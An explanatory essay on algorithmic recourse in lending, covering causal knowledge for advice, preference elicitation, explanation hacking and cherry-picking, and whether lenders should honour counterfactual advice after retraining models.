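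Choosing whom to advise can prevent wasted effort. On one artificial dataset, advising every eligible person instead of a selection raised acceptance only from 13.9% to 14.4%, but more than doubled the effort people spent without success. On German credit data, 31.2% of initially refused people were accepted when everyone followed their advice, and 20.9% when only half did. Acceptances fell by only a third because those who acted faced fewer rivals. A lender therefore cannot estimate an applicant's chances without also estimating how many others will follow its advice.

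The method selects whom to advise based only on total effort and total acceptance, so it can benefit one group more than another. On another set of census data, it gave advice to about 84% of the eligible men but only 67% of the eligible women. Compared with no advice, acceptance rose by about 23 percentage points among initially refused men and 11 among initially refused women.

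## Who has the causal knowledge that reliable advice requires?

A lender needs to know several things to give the applicant at (5, 2) reliable advice: which features each of her possible actions would change, how those features affect one another, and which of them help cause repayment. It also needs to know how hard each action would be for her and how its own model will change before she reapplies. Nobody knows all of this. The lender may have bought its model from an outside developer, who knows the model's weights but not the lender's plans for the pass mark.

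| What the advice depends on | Who knows most about it | What they usually don't know |
|---|---|---|
| What an action does to the features | The applicant, who knows what a new job would pay | Which features the model uses |
| How the features affect one another | Domain experts, such as credit analysts, who can draw a causal graph | The exact equations |
| Which features help cause the outcome | Domain experts, and lenders that follow borrowers over time | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
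| How hard each action is for this person | The applicant | How to express it in numbers |
| How the model will change | The lender for changes of policy, the developer for refits | What next year's data will look like |

Regulators have none of these facts, but they decide what lenders must tell applicants. The American credit rules require little causal knowledge. According to Barocas and colleagues, the official guidance suggests that a lender find its reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. The lender need not tell the applicant how or why a factor counted against her, so listing "length of residence" is enough. Barocas and colleagues want the law to make lenders disclose at least how they generate their explanations. The applicant would then know whether the lender had compared her with an average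 or with the decision boundary, but she still would not know what would happen if she changed jobs.

### What the lender cannot see

Suppose two people apply, each with an income of $50,000 and savings of $2,000. One lives with her parents and could save $1,000 a month. The other supports a sick relative and can save almost nothing, but her employer has offered her a promotion. A method that uses only income and savings will give them the same advice.

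Barocas and colleagues argue that lenders cannot fully avoid this problem, because how much a change would burden an applicant depends on parts of the applicant's life that no credit model covers. In one of their examples, a man wants to change jobs to get better health insurance. If the lender tells him that more time with his present employer would get him the loan, he can follow the advice only by giving up the better insurance. Lenders can also undervalue a change such as a higher income, which might be a harder route to the loan but would help the applicant in many other ways.

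A lender could try to learn more about applicants' health, families and plans, but this creates what Barocas and colleagues call an autonomy paradox. Explanations are supposed to give people more control over their lives, but to tailor them the lender has to collect private information, and privacy is part of that control. Barocas and colleagues draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the social setting it belongs to. If lenders looked at applicants' friendships on social media, people might choose or hide their friends to get credit.

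Barocas and colleagues acknowledge that giving up private information does not always reduce a person's autonomy. Clients tell their lawyers very private things, and hardly anyone thinks this reduces the clients' autonomy. But lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, while lenders have no such duty to applicants. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for organisations that explain their decisions. It would limit how a lender could use applicants' information, but the lender would still have to collect it.

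### Letting applicants fill the gaps

The lender can collect less information if it gives the applicant several options and lets her choose. The man who needs health insurance could then ignore the advice to stay in his job. Some companies offer simulators, in which people enter possible changes to their finances and see an estimated credit score. A simulator that listed length of employment might have warned the applicant whose better-paid job reset it. She would still have had to work out how the new job would change each feature, but people often know this about their own lives.

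Barocas and colleagues object that these tools may reveal enough to reconstruct the model. The loan applicant's flipset included (5, 5) and (8, 2). Anyone who knows that the rule is linear can recover x1 + x2 = 10 from those two points. A linear rule with 20 features would take 20 such points, which a simulator could supply in an afternoon. Lenders that worry about copying or gaming are therefore unlikely to let people explore the model freely.

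A lender can also ask people about their preferences without asking for their reasons. In an example from *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022), a lender advises a borrower to cut her monthly expenses, although an illness has left her with high medical bills. With the paper's method, PEAR, the lender shows her a few plans that would each get her approved and asks which she prefers. If she keeps rejecting plans that cut her expenses, PEAR estimates that such cuts are hard for her, and the lender need not learn about the illness. This eases the autonomy paradox but doesn't remove it, since her choices still reveal something about her life.

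PEAR assigns a change in feature k the cost

cost = w_k · |change in feature k| + Σ w_jk · s_j

where the s_j are the current values of other features that make the change easier or harder. The weights w differ from person to person. PEAR starts with a range of plausible weights and updates it after each answer. Suppose a $10,000 raise takes 5 units of effort, or only 1 for someone with a professional certificate, and the certificate itself takes 3. Getting the certificate and then the raise takes 4 units, so the longer plan is the easier one.

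De Toni and colleagues argue that people can say how hard a change would be for them more easily than anyone can establish its causal effects. An applicant may know that a degree would make a raise easier to get without knowing how much it would add to her salary. Their method, PEAR, therefore leaves out causal effects and assumes that each action changes only the feature it targets. Its plans can fail if, for example, a new job also resets the applicant's length of employment.

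PEAR was tested on simulated users who answered ten questions with some random error. On census data about income, it found a successful plan for nearly every user, with an average effort score of 147. A method that assumed average preferences for everyone succeeded for 90% of users with an average score of 286, and another method succeeded for 78% with a score of 154. On the Give Me Some Credit data, PEAR succeeded for 89% with a score of 100, and the second of these methods succeeded for 57% with a score of 101. PEAR's main advantage over that method was therefore that it helped more users.

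The paper also reports that personal plans cost at least 50% less, but it measures only the excess cost over each user's ideal plan. That excess fell by roughly 55% to 91%, so the total cost of a plan fell by a smaller percentage. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) presents a method that also learns people's preferences first, then looks for advice that accounts for all the costs that remain plausible.

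### Advice without the exact equations

An applicant can say how hard it would be to get a raise, but she may not know how much of it she would save. In the earlier example, savings rose by exactly $1,000 for each extra $10,000 of income, so a $15,000 raise was enough. A lender can estimate the average relation between income and savings from its records, but hers may differ.

Even a randomised trial may not show whether advice will work for a particular person, as an example adapted from Plečko and colleagues shows. Suppose the pass mark is 1, and scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 without a training course and the same curve centred on 1 with it. Everyone might gain exactly one point, or the course might reverse people's positions, so that someone who would have been half a point above average without it ends up half a point below average with it. A trial would produce the same two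 curves in both cases. But an applicant who would score 0.5 without the course will pass with 1.5 if everyone gains equally, and fail with 0.5 if positions reverse.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. If an action affects other features, a lender that doesn't know the true equations cannot in general guarantee that the action will succeed, no matter how much data it has or what type. In the loan example, the lender can guarantee the effect of saving more, because savings do not affect income, but not the effect of a raise.

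They therefore look for advice that will probably work, in two ways. The individual method assumes that unobserved factors simply add a bell-shaped random amount to each feature. It considers many equations that fit the data, weights them by how plausible they are, and predicts a range of results for the person. The subgroup method needs only the causal graph and, like the subgroup version of improvement-focused recourse, averages over people who share the features that the action cannot affect. Both methods require

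average score − γ · (standard deviation of the score) ≥ pass mark

where a larger γ makes the advice more cautious. Suppose the lender thinks the loan applicant will save an extra $1,000 for each $10,000 of a raise, with a standard deviation of $250. If her raise is r, in tens of thousands of dollars, her average total is 7 + 2r and its standard deviation is 0.25r. With γ = 2, she needs 7 + 1.5r ≥ 10, which is a raise of $20,000. The lender's uncertainty costs her an extra $5,000.

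Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on simulated loan applications with seven variables, including education, income and savings. The table shows how often the advice worked under the true equations, followed by the average size of the changes it required, as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Knowledge of the equations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
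| True equations | 100%, 15.8 | 100%, 11.0 | 100%, 15.2 |
| One fitted set of straight lines | 19%, 15.4 | 80%, 11.0 | 94%, 15.6 |
| One fitted set of flexible curves | 41%, 15.6 | 87%, 11.1 | 92%, 15.1 |
| Individual method | 100%, 18.0 | 100%, 11.7 | 100%, 16.3 |
| Subgroup method | 94%, 23.7 | 95%, 12.0 | 100%, 17.9 |

With logistic regression, advice from the fitted lines required almost as much effort as advice from the true equations, but it failed four times out of five. It aimed exactly at the decision boundary, where a small error in the equations can cause a refusal. The individual method avoided these failures with 14% more effort than the true equations required, and the subgroup method avoided most of them with 50% more. Some of the improvement must come from the safety margin, which the methods using a single set of equations lacked. In a smaller test whose equations broke the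 assumption of additive random factors, the subgroup method's advice always worked and the individual method's worked 95% of the time.

Every method in these tests had the correct causal graph, and no hidden factor influenced two variables at once. The results therefore show how much worse the advice becomes when the equations are unknown, but not when the graph is wrong. If experts can draw only part of the graph, or suspect a hidden common cause, Karimi and colleagues recommend limiting the advice to actions whose effects the data can still determine.

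### Learning from people who come back

The trial of the training course could not show whether everyone gains one point or the course reverses people's positions, but records of the same people before and after they act can. People who scored high before the course will still score high afterwards if everyone gains one point, but will score low if positions reverse. This works only if the unobserved factors behind their scores mostly persist, and Plečko and colleagues have developed ways to estimate how much they do.

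They compare each person with others who share the same causes. The loan applicant at (5, 2) has unusually low savings for her income. If she gets a $15,000 raise and keeps her position among people with her new income, she will have savings of $3,500 and a total of exactly 10. If her position does not persist at all, her expected savings are those of a typical person who earns $65,000, or $6,500, and her expected total is 13. The number τ measures how strongly positions persist. It ranges from 1, when everyone keeps their place, to −1, when the order reverses, and is 0 when old positions do not help predict new ones.

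Ordinary records, with one observation per person, contain no information about τ. A lender that has only these can try several values of τ and see how much its predictions vary. Once some applicants have returned, it can estimate τ and test whether Frank's copula, a standard formula for persistence, fits their records. Plečko and colleagues simulated 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after records based on the HELOC credit data. Their test seldom rejected the formula when it was correct, and usually rejected it when people's positions always rose after they acted.

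When the formula fails, the lender can predict a person's new features directly from her old features and the new values of their causes. In a simulation with 10,000 initial records and a second record for every refused person, this method predicted better than one that ignored the old features. No real applicants acted on advice in these tests.

Plečko and colleagues assume that no hidden factor influences several features at once, and that whether a refused person acts depends only on what the lender has recorded. If only the most determined people follow the advice, and determination also helps them succeed, their results will make the advice look better than it is for everyone else. The lender must also give some advice before it can learn from the results, so the first applicants bear the risk of advice based on poorer information.

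### Learning from changes in the rule

Lenders can also learn about causes from how people respond when a decision rule changes. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) imagine a university whose records show that students' school grades and the make of their parents' car both predict success, but only the grades affect it. If the two measures always agree in past data, a rule that uses only grades fits the data as well as one that weights both equally.

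Suppose the university uses the half-and-half rule, and families start arriving in rented cars that score two points higher. Their children's predicted success rises by one point, but their actual success does not change. When the university refits its rule on these students, the weight on cars falls, which corrects the mistake without a deliberate experiment, but only after families have paid for the cars.

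Bechavod and colleagues prove that repeated refitting recovers the effect of each feature that enough people change, but it may reveal nothing about the others. In one of their examples, two features matter, but the first rule favours the less important one. Everyone changes that feature, and the refitted rule gives the other no weight, so nobody ever changes it. They solve this by putting a large weight on features that nobody has yet changed whenever the data leave those weights undetermined. People then have a reason to change these features, even though some may turn out to have no effect.

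The proof assumes that no hidden factor influences both the features and the outcome, and that changing one feature does not affect the others. The changes must also be genuine. If many applicants borrowed money from relatives to raise their recorded savings, the lender might conclude that savings do not help people repay, although real savings do.

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, allow for hidden common causes. In their example, a student's social background affects both her test scores and her success at university, so the two go together even if better scores do not cause success. They use the admission rule as an instrument, which is something that changes the features but affects the outcome only through them and has no connection with the hidden factors. For a single feature, the calculation is

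effect of the feature = change in average outcome ÷ change in average feature

where both changes result from a change in the rule. Suppose the university gives more weight to the SAT, an admissions test. Applicants prepare more and their average score rises by 40 points, but their later university grades stay the same. The estimated effect is 0/40 = 0. If more weight on school grades raises those by 0.2 points and university grades by 0.1, the effect is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. With several features, two regressions do the same job.

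Harris and colleagues simulated applicants using records of 1,000 students, setting the true effect on university grades to 0 for SAT scores and 0.5 for school grades. Ordinary regression gave a false estimate that 100 more SAT points would raise university grades by about 0.05 points, and more data did not remove the error. The estimates from their own method approached the true effects over 5,000 applicants.

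A lender's history of retraining may not be a suitable instrument, however. If the lender changed its rule because a recession had made applicants poorer, the rule is connected with their circumstances, and the calculation can go wrong. The lender can avoid this by varying its rule at random, but then luck partly decides who gets a loan. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that people may see this as unfair, and suggest keeping the variation within acceptable limits. But their bound on the error is proportional to

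1 / (σ²·√n)

where σ² is the variance of the rule's weights and n is the number of applicants. If the lender halves the variance to treat people more equally, it needs four times as many applicants for the same guarantee.

The people who take part in the experiment may also not benefit from it. Harris and colleagues prove that a rule with the true causal weights gives similar scores to people who are similar in the features that matter and in their ability to improve them. Under other rules, such people's scores can differ by any amount, for instance because one person is better at raising a feature that doesn't affect the outcome. Later applicants would be scored by the fairer rule, but only after earlier applicants had put effort into whatever the random rules rewarded.

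Both methods also need conditions that lenders rarely meet. Applicants must know the decision rule and respond to it sensibly, but lenders usually keep their rules secret. The decision-maker must observe everyone's outcome, but a lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. A gentler experiment might be to recommend to each applicant one of several workable options, chosen at random, and then follow those who get loans. Everyone would still face the same decision rule, although some would get harder recommendations.

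### Reading a model's behaviour as a fact about the world

Recipients may infer causes from an explanation even when nobody has established them. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 people in total. People who saw counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions became more likely to believe that the features it used were real-world causes. Similarly, an applicant who learns that $3,000 more in savings would have got her the loan might conclude that saving makes people better at repaying. That may be true, but the lender's statement is about its model and gives her no evidence for it.

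In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn told participants that AI systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causal. This warning weakened the effect of the explanations on people's beliefs. Lenders could add a similar warning to their letters at almost no cost, but an applicant who heeds it still won't know whether saving more would help her repay.

Specialists also misread feature attributions as causal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists examples from published applied papers, such as the claim that a feature with a higher score matters more for the underlying phenomenon. No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) sets out conditions under which changing a model's input reveals a real cause, but warns that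 unobserved variables can make the conclusion wrong.

People also misread what an explanation implies about the model itself. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants who saw how a feature affected one applicant's prediction assumed the feature would affect other applicants the same way. That assumption is correct for the rule x1 + x2 ≥ 10, where $1,000 in savings adds one point for everyone, but it can be badly wrong for a neural network. Someone who copies the advice that worked for a friend may be making this mistake.

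Misreading an explanation can affect professionals' decisions too. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used an XGBoost model to help judge jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a feature that conflicted with their existing beliefs. Wan and colleagues argue that such a feature draws attention away from other relevant ones, and that people then give it too much causal importance. The evidence that decisions got worse is stronger than the evidence that causal misreading was the reason.

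## Should explanations aim at action or at understanding?

People can't always change the main reason for a refusal. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of their age, but tells them that they would have been approved with less debt. This is true, and the applicant can act on it, but it leaves out the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should aim at understanding. Their opponents reply that people need to know what to do next, and that telling applicants they were refused because of their age doesn't help them get a loan.

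### The case for advice

Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) point out that being refused the loan disrupts the whole plan, and that people can make a new one only if they know what would get them approved. One bad decision can also lead to others. They cite a study of licence suspensions in New Jersey, where 42% of the drivers affected reported losing their jobs.

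Venkatasubramanian and Alfano treat recourse as what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a modally robust good, which provides a benefit in a range of possible situations as well as in the actual one. A friend, for example, would still help you if helping became inconvenient. Similarly, people have recourse if they could get unfavourable decisions reversed in many different circumstances, and know that they could. One successful reapplication is not enough. Having recourse in this sense lets people commit to long-term plans.

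Much of the advice tested in earlier sections falls short of this standard. An applicant can't plan around advice that can become invalid when the model is retrained with a new random seed. The argument therefore supports advice that a lender will honour much more than the one-off counterfactuals that most software produces.

One objection to recourse is that it gives struggling people another task and distracts from the reasons they are struggling. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano answer that recourse already exists but is unequally shared, since a wealthy person can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled. They do worry that recommending a action can imply blame. If a would-be pilot with poor eyesight could qualify only through risky surgery, recommending the surgery suggests that anyone who declines it has only themselves to blame. They propose a limit on how demanding a recommendation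 can be, above which the organisation would still describe the easiest route but warn that it is probably not worth taking. Counting these warnings would also show where the system itself needs reform.

Supporters of advice, in turn, object to explanations that only list the main reasons. Cheon and colleagues call these "reasons without recourse" when changing the listed features would not lead to approval. A letter to the 65-year-old that listed only age would be an example.

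### What the advice leaves out

Advice to reduce debt treats a loan refusal as a problem for the borrower to solve. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that this shifts responsibility away from the bank, which chose to use a model that counts age against people. The advice also implicitly assumes that the decision was acceptable. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related criticism that work on recourse usually starts after someone has fixed the target, such as credit or a job.

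Advice that works can still hide that a decision was unfair. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more in income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and is accepted. But Bob also knew that the model would have accepted her at once if she had been a man. His advice was valid, but because it left this out, Alice lost two years and a strong case against the decision.

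Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish recourse from appeal, and want every letter to explain how to appeal. But they mean appeals against errors in a person's record, and Alice's record is correct. They leave unfair rules to regular audits by panels of experts and affected people. Such audits might eventually find Bob's model unfair, but they would not tell Alice that she had been a victim of it.

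### Choosing among true explanations

A lender can nearly always find a true counterfactual that suits it. For example, the applicant at (5, 2) was refused under the rule x1 + x2 ≥ 10. There are 5,151 possible combinations of a raise of up to $50,000, in steps of $1,000, and extra savings of up to $10,000, in steps of $100. Of these, 4,686 would have got her the loan, and the lender could truthfully put any of them in her letter.

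Some choice among explanations is unavoidable. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one rejected credit applicant and got widely varying explanations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that many of the usual quality measures conflict, so they don't determine which explanation to choose. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the choice explanation hacking when it serves the interests of whoever provides the explanation.

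Hinns and colleagues give a formal definition of a similar practice, which they call cherry-picking. A provider has a set of possible explanations and a rule for ranking them, and cherry-picks if it reports any explanation except the top one. The difficulty is that the provider can choose the rule after seeing the explanations. In one of their examples, a 30-year-old woman in a temporary job earns €25,000, and these are two of the changes that would get her a loan:

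| Change | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €28,000 and be a man | 2 | 1.04 |
| Earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31 | 3 | 1.02 |

The lender has to reveal that gender matters if it ranks explanations by the number of features changed, but it can report the other change if it ranks them by distance, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. Both rules are standard, so neither would look odd to an outsider.

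Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect a provider cherry-picking explanations. In their test on census income data, the provider claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong. Among the first 100 cases, eight of the reported explanations required more changes than an available alternative. In another test, they ran the search 100 times with all features allowed and 100 times without the sensitive ones. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average, because this method stops at the first change that works and can miss better ones. An auditor who relied on the average number of changes could therefore prefer the cherry-picked explanations.

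*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a lender could train a model so that its explanations mislead. Many search methods start from a person's data and improve a proposed change step by step until no small step helps, so the result depends on the starting point. The paper's neural networks were trained so that searches from people's real data usually produced similarly demanding advice for both groups. If the lender first shifted the favoured group's data slightly, for instance by adding half a year to a man's age, the search produced advice that was much easier to follow. An auditor who ran the ordinary search would see roughly equal treatment.

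With one search method, on data about violent crime in American communities, the shift made advice for the favoured group up to 20 times less demanding. That group was the communities that are not mostly Black, so no individual was receiving advice. The other three methods made the advice 2.3 to 4.5 times less demanding on the same data. On German credit data, which is closer to lending, the reduction was about twofold for all four methods. The manipulated networks lost at most 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Adding random noise to the search's starting point cut the 20-fold advantage to 1.2-fold, although the network in that test was also less accurate. The experiments show that a lender could do this but provide no evidence that any lender has.

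Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose fixing the kind of explanation in advance, much as scientists pre-register their analyses, to leave less room for hacking. Hinns and colleagues likewise want each industry to agree on its methods, ranking rules and random seeds beforehand. They warn that even when an explanation is perfectly reproducible, the provider may have tried others and discarded them.

Explanations aimed at understanding have the same problem, because the "main reason" also depends on the lender's choices. In the earlier SHAP example, the applicant's main reason changed from savings to income when the lender compared her with richer people. Slack and colleagues also cite earlier work in which LIME and SHAP hid a model's biases. A lender could try to conceal the role of age with a list of reasons as well as with advice, so there is a strong case for fixing the method in advance whichever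 kind of explanation the lender gives.

### Separate explanations for audit and for advice

König and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that a single explanation should not have to serve both action and understanding. They imagine an insurer that predicts a car's risk from whether the owner drives it and whether it is a minivan. Only the first affects the risk, but the model also predicts lower risk for minivans because defensive drivers tend to choose them. An auditor needs to know this. But the insurer should not advise customers to buy minivans, because that would be gaming the model, lowering the predicted risk without lowering the actual risk.

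An audit explanation has to describe the model accurately, while advice has to reflect the process that produces the outcome. König and colleagues recommend giving people audit explanations on request, but guaranteeing only the advice that leads to real improvement. A customer who learns from an audit explanation that minivans are cheaper to insure can still buy one, but at their own risk. The two kinds of explanation converge if the model can predict accurately from the causes of the outcome alone.

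Sullivan had made a similar argument in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, written with Philippe Verreault-Julien. The paper treats recourse as a recommendation, not an explanation, and holds that such advice should be judged by whether it gives people real options.

The weakness of König and colleagues' proposal is that people receive an audit explanation only on request. Those who most need one may be the people whose advice gives them the least reason to suspect a problem. Alice, for example, had a reasonable-sounding answer and no reason to ask for another.

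*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) strengthens the argument for separation. One counterfactual can hardly serve both recourse, which aims to change a future decision, and contesting, which aims to overturn a past one, because the two tend to need different features. Advice has to concern things a person can change, but the best grounds for a complaint are often things like race, sex and age, which they can't easily change.

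Huang and Grote also think that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remedy is too limited. Suppose an employer rejects a man mainly because he lacks experience, but would have hired him with the same experience if he had been white. He has grounds to contest the decision even though race was not the main reason, but an explanation that gave only the main reason would not reveal those grounds. A full check also has to cover combinations of changes, because a model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if either her race or her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Two such features give three combinations to test, and five give 31, even if each feature has only two values.

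Some mistakes are easier to find without a counterfactual. If a bank has the wrong figure for an applicant's debts, the simplest remedy is to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. For other cases, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. This makes it harder for the lender to select what people see, and lets people use facts about themselves that they would rather not disclose. But it is expensive, and the answers could help people copy or game the model. Huang and Grote accept these drawbacks in order to give individuals some power over decisions, but leave open when the drawbacks would be too great.

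### What lasts when the model changes

Exact knowledge of a model goes out of date as quickly as advice based on it. If the lender had given the applicant at (5, 2) its complete rule instead of advice, she would still have been rejected after the refit, because she could not have learned from the old rule that savings would soon count for less.

Rough knowledge of a model can stay correct for longer than detailed knowledge, as Ozechi's fraud experiment suggested. Someone who knew that income and savings both count would still be right after the model was retrained. But that knowledge lasts partly because it is less specific, and it wouldn't tell them how much to save.

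Leaving out the main reason can make advice fail even if the model isn't retrained. Suppose the lender subtracts 4 points at age 65 and one more point for each year after that. A 65-year-old with an income of $60,000 and savings of $5,000 scores 6 + 5 − 4 = 7. The lender correctly says that $3,000 more in savings would have been enough. Saving that much at $250 a month takes a year, and by then the applicant's score is 6 + 8 − 5 = 9, which is still too low.

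Better advice could have allowed for the extra year without mentioning age, so the forecast is partly at fault. But the borrower is now worse off than someone who knew the reason. They may conclude that they should have saved faster, although with each further year they would gain three points from saving and lose only one to age. If they had known the reason, they could have looked for a lender that treats age differently, or disputed the rule a year earlier.

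Retraining matters much less to someone contesting a past decision, because the old model made that decision. Unlike advice, an audit explanation stays valid after retraining, provided the lender keeps a copy of the old model on which to test people's questions. If a lender overwrites its model at every refit, Huang and Grote's proposal cannot be carried out for anyone who complains after the old model is gone.

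### Where the two sides still differ

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants only one kind of explanation. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that lenders may also give advice, as long as they always include an explanation that aims at understanding. On the other side, Karimi and colleagues say in their survey that a person has been given recourse only if they learn both why the lender refused and how to succeed in future. In practice, the two sides disagree about what people should get without asking, and what should come first when a notice has room for only a few reasons.

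Part of that is a question of values, which no experiment can settle. If the 65-year-old pays off some debt and gets the loan without the bank ever mentioning age, someone who cares mainly about people's ability to carry out their plans may see little harm. But anyone who thinks people are owed the reasons for decisions about them will still think the bank wronged the applicant.

Other differences are empirical. One is how often the main reasons for a decision differ from the useful advice, which varied a great deal between the lending datasets that Cheon and colleagues tested. Another is whether people follow advice. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, note that the field had assumed, without evidence, that people accept and act on the advice that requires the smallest change.

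A lender could study several of these questions at once by sending the main reasons to one group of rejected applicants, advice to a second and both to a third. It could then follow all three groups through the model's next refit to see who reapplied, succeeded, complained or blamed themselves. Only lenders are well placed to measure how often they hack their explanations.

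## Must a decision-maker honour its advice after the model changes?

The applicant who saved $3,000 on her lender's advice scored 9.5 under the retrained model and was refused again. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues argue the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. The lender would have to grant credit to any rejected applicant who made the recommended changes, however much its model had changed, so this applicant would get her loan. Barocas and colleagues do not say whether they agree, but they take the proposal as a sign that advice without such a guarantee may stop working before the applicant has finished following it.

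Wachter and colleagues' own wording about future decisions is milder. They write that organisations "could contractually agree" to give a person the outcome she wants if she meets the terms of the counterfactual "within a specified period of time". Such a contract would be voluntary and have a deadline, so it would help the applicant only if her lender had chosen to offer one and she finished saving in time.

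They mention the contract alongside the idea of freezing the model for each individual, but the two can lead to different decisions. If the applicant gets a $5,000 raise and saves $2,500, she reaches (5.5, 4.5). The frozen model would accept her because her total is 10, but a contract to lend once she has saved $3,000 would not cover her. If she instead saves the $3,000 but moves to a job that pays $10,000 less, she reaches (4, 5). The contract would cover her because she has done what the letter asked, but the frozen model would refuse her because her total is 9. To exclude such cases from the contract, the lender would have to list every feature that must not get worse, and a complete list would reveal a good deal about its model.

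### What it costs to keep the promise

Suppose a loan earns the lender $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses it $6,000 otherwise. If the chance of repayment is p, the lender's average result is

1,000·p − 6,000·(1 − p) = 7,000·p − 6,000

This is zero when p is 6/7, or about 86%, so a lender that wants to avoid losses would set its pass mark there. Every percentage point below that costs $70 on average. If the new model estimates the returning applicant's chance of repaying at 80%, honouring the promise costs the lender $400.

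| Chance of repayment | Lender's average result |
|---|---|
| 95% | +$650 |
| 90% | +$300 |
| 86% | about $0 |
| 80% | −$400 |
| 70% | −$1,100 |
| 60% | −$1,800 |

Refusing her avoids that loss but wastes some of her effort, and how much depends on what she did. She still has her $3,000, so she has mostly lost the use of it during the year. Someone who paid $2,000 for a training course just to qualify for the loan may have lost nearly all of it, which is far more than the lender saves by refusing.

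The $400 is also only as reliable as the new model. If the lender retrained on the same data with a new random seed, it has little reason to trust the new estimate of 80% over the old one of 86%. At the midpoint, 83%, the average loss is $200. In a recession, however, the new estimate reflects a real change in who repays, and that change affects all the lender's promises at once. If a thousand people return, each with a 60% chance of repaying, keeping the promises costs $1.8 million, in a year when many of the lender's other loans are probably failing too.

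A lender can treat losses from routine refits much as an insurer treats claims. If 100 people follow its advice and the new model would refuse 30 of them, whose average chance of repaying is 80%, honouring the advice costs the lender $12,000, or $120 for each person who followed it. The lender decides when to retrain and can spread this cost over many customers, but an applicant can do neither. This is a good reason for the lender to bear the risk of its own routine refits, but a much weaker reason for it to bear the whole risk of a recession.

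The promise also affects other people. Another applicant at (5, 5) who never received a letter would be refused despite having identical finances. The lender could argue that only one of them relied on its word. But if it can fund only a fixed number of loans, keeping a promise may mean refusing someone with a better chance of repaying. The loan could also harm the person who gets it, since at 80% she has a one in five chance of defaulting, compared with about one in seven for someone at the old pass mark.

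The lender could keep its promise but charge more. At an 80% chance of repayment, it would break even by earning $1,500 on a repaid loan instead of $1,000. But higher payments might make her more likely to default, and she might not want the loan at that price. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who would accept only a low interest rate but is given a counterfactual explanation of how to qualify for an expensive loan. She may not realise that a cheaper one was possible. So a promise that leaves out the interest rate could be worth very little.

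### Expiry dates, odds and notice

An expiry date limits how long the lender is exposed to changes in the economy, but the promise must last beyond the next refit and give the applicant enough time to follow the advice. A promise that ends at the next refit adds nothing, because the old model stays in force until then. Six months is too short for our applicant, who needs to save $3,000 and can save only $1,500 in that time. A lender might therefore allow six months for paying off a small debt and eighteen for saving the $3,000.

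The lender could also promise to lend unless the new model puts the chance of repayment below a floor, such as 75%. A 75% floor would cap its average loss at $750 per loan and release it from most of its promises in a severe recession. But the lender would estimate the chance with its own model, so an outsider would need some way to check that it had not lowered the estimate to escape its promises.

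A lender that will not promise to honour its advice can still use its old models to estimate how likely the advice is to last, and tell applicants the odds. The odds matter most to applicants who must spend money to follow the advice. If an applicant would pay $500 for a course and values the loan at $1,500, the advice is worth following only if it has more than a one in three chance of working. An applicant who is advised to save money and would have done so anyway might reasonably go ahead at lower odds. But a lender loses nothing by overstating the odds unless someone checks its record.

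Notice of retraining helps people who are still following the advice. Suppose the lender adopts the rule 1.2·x1 + 0.7·x2 ≥ 10 when the applicant has been saving for six months and has reached (5, 3.5). Under the old rule, she needed another $1,500 in savings. She now needs about $2,214, which will take her nine months instead of six. If the lender tells her this, she can at least avoid planning around a loan she won't get, and she can keep saving, try for a raise of about $13,000 instead, or go to another lender.

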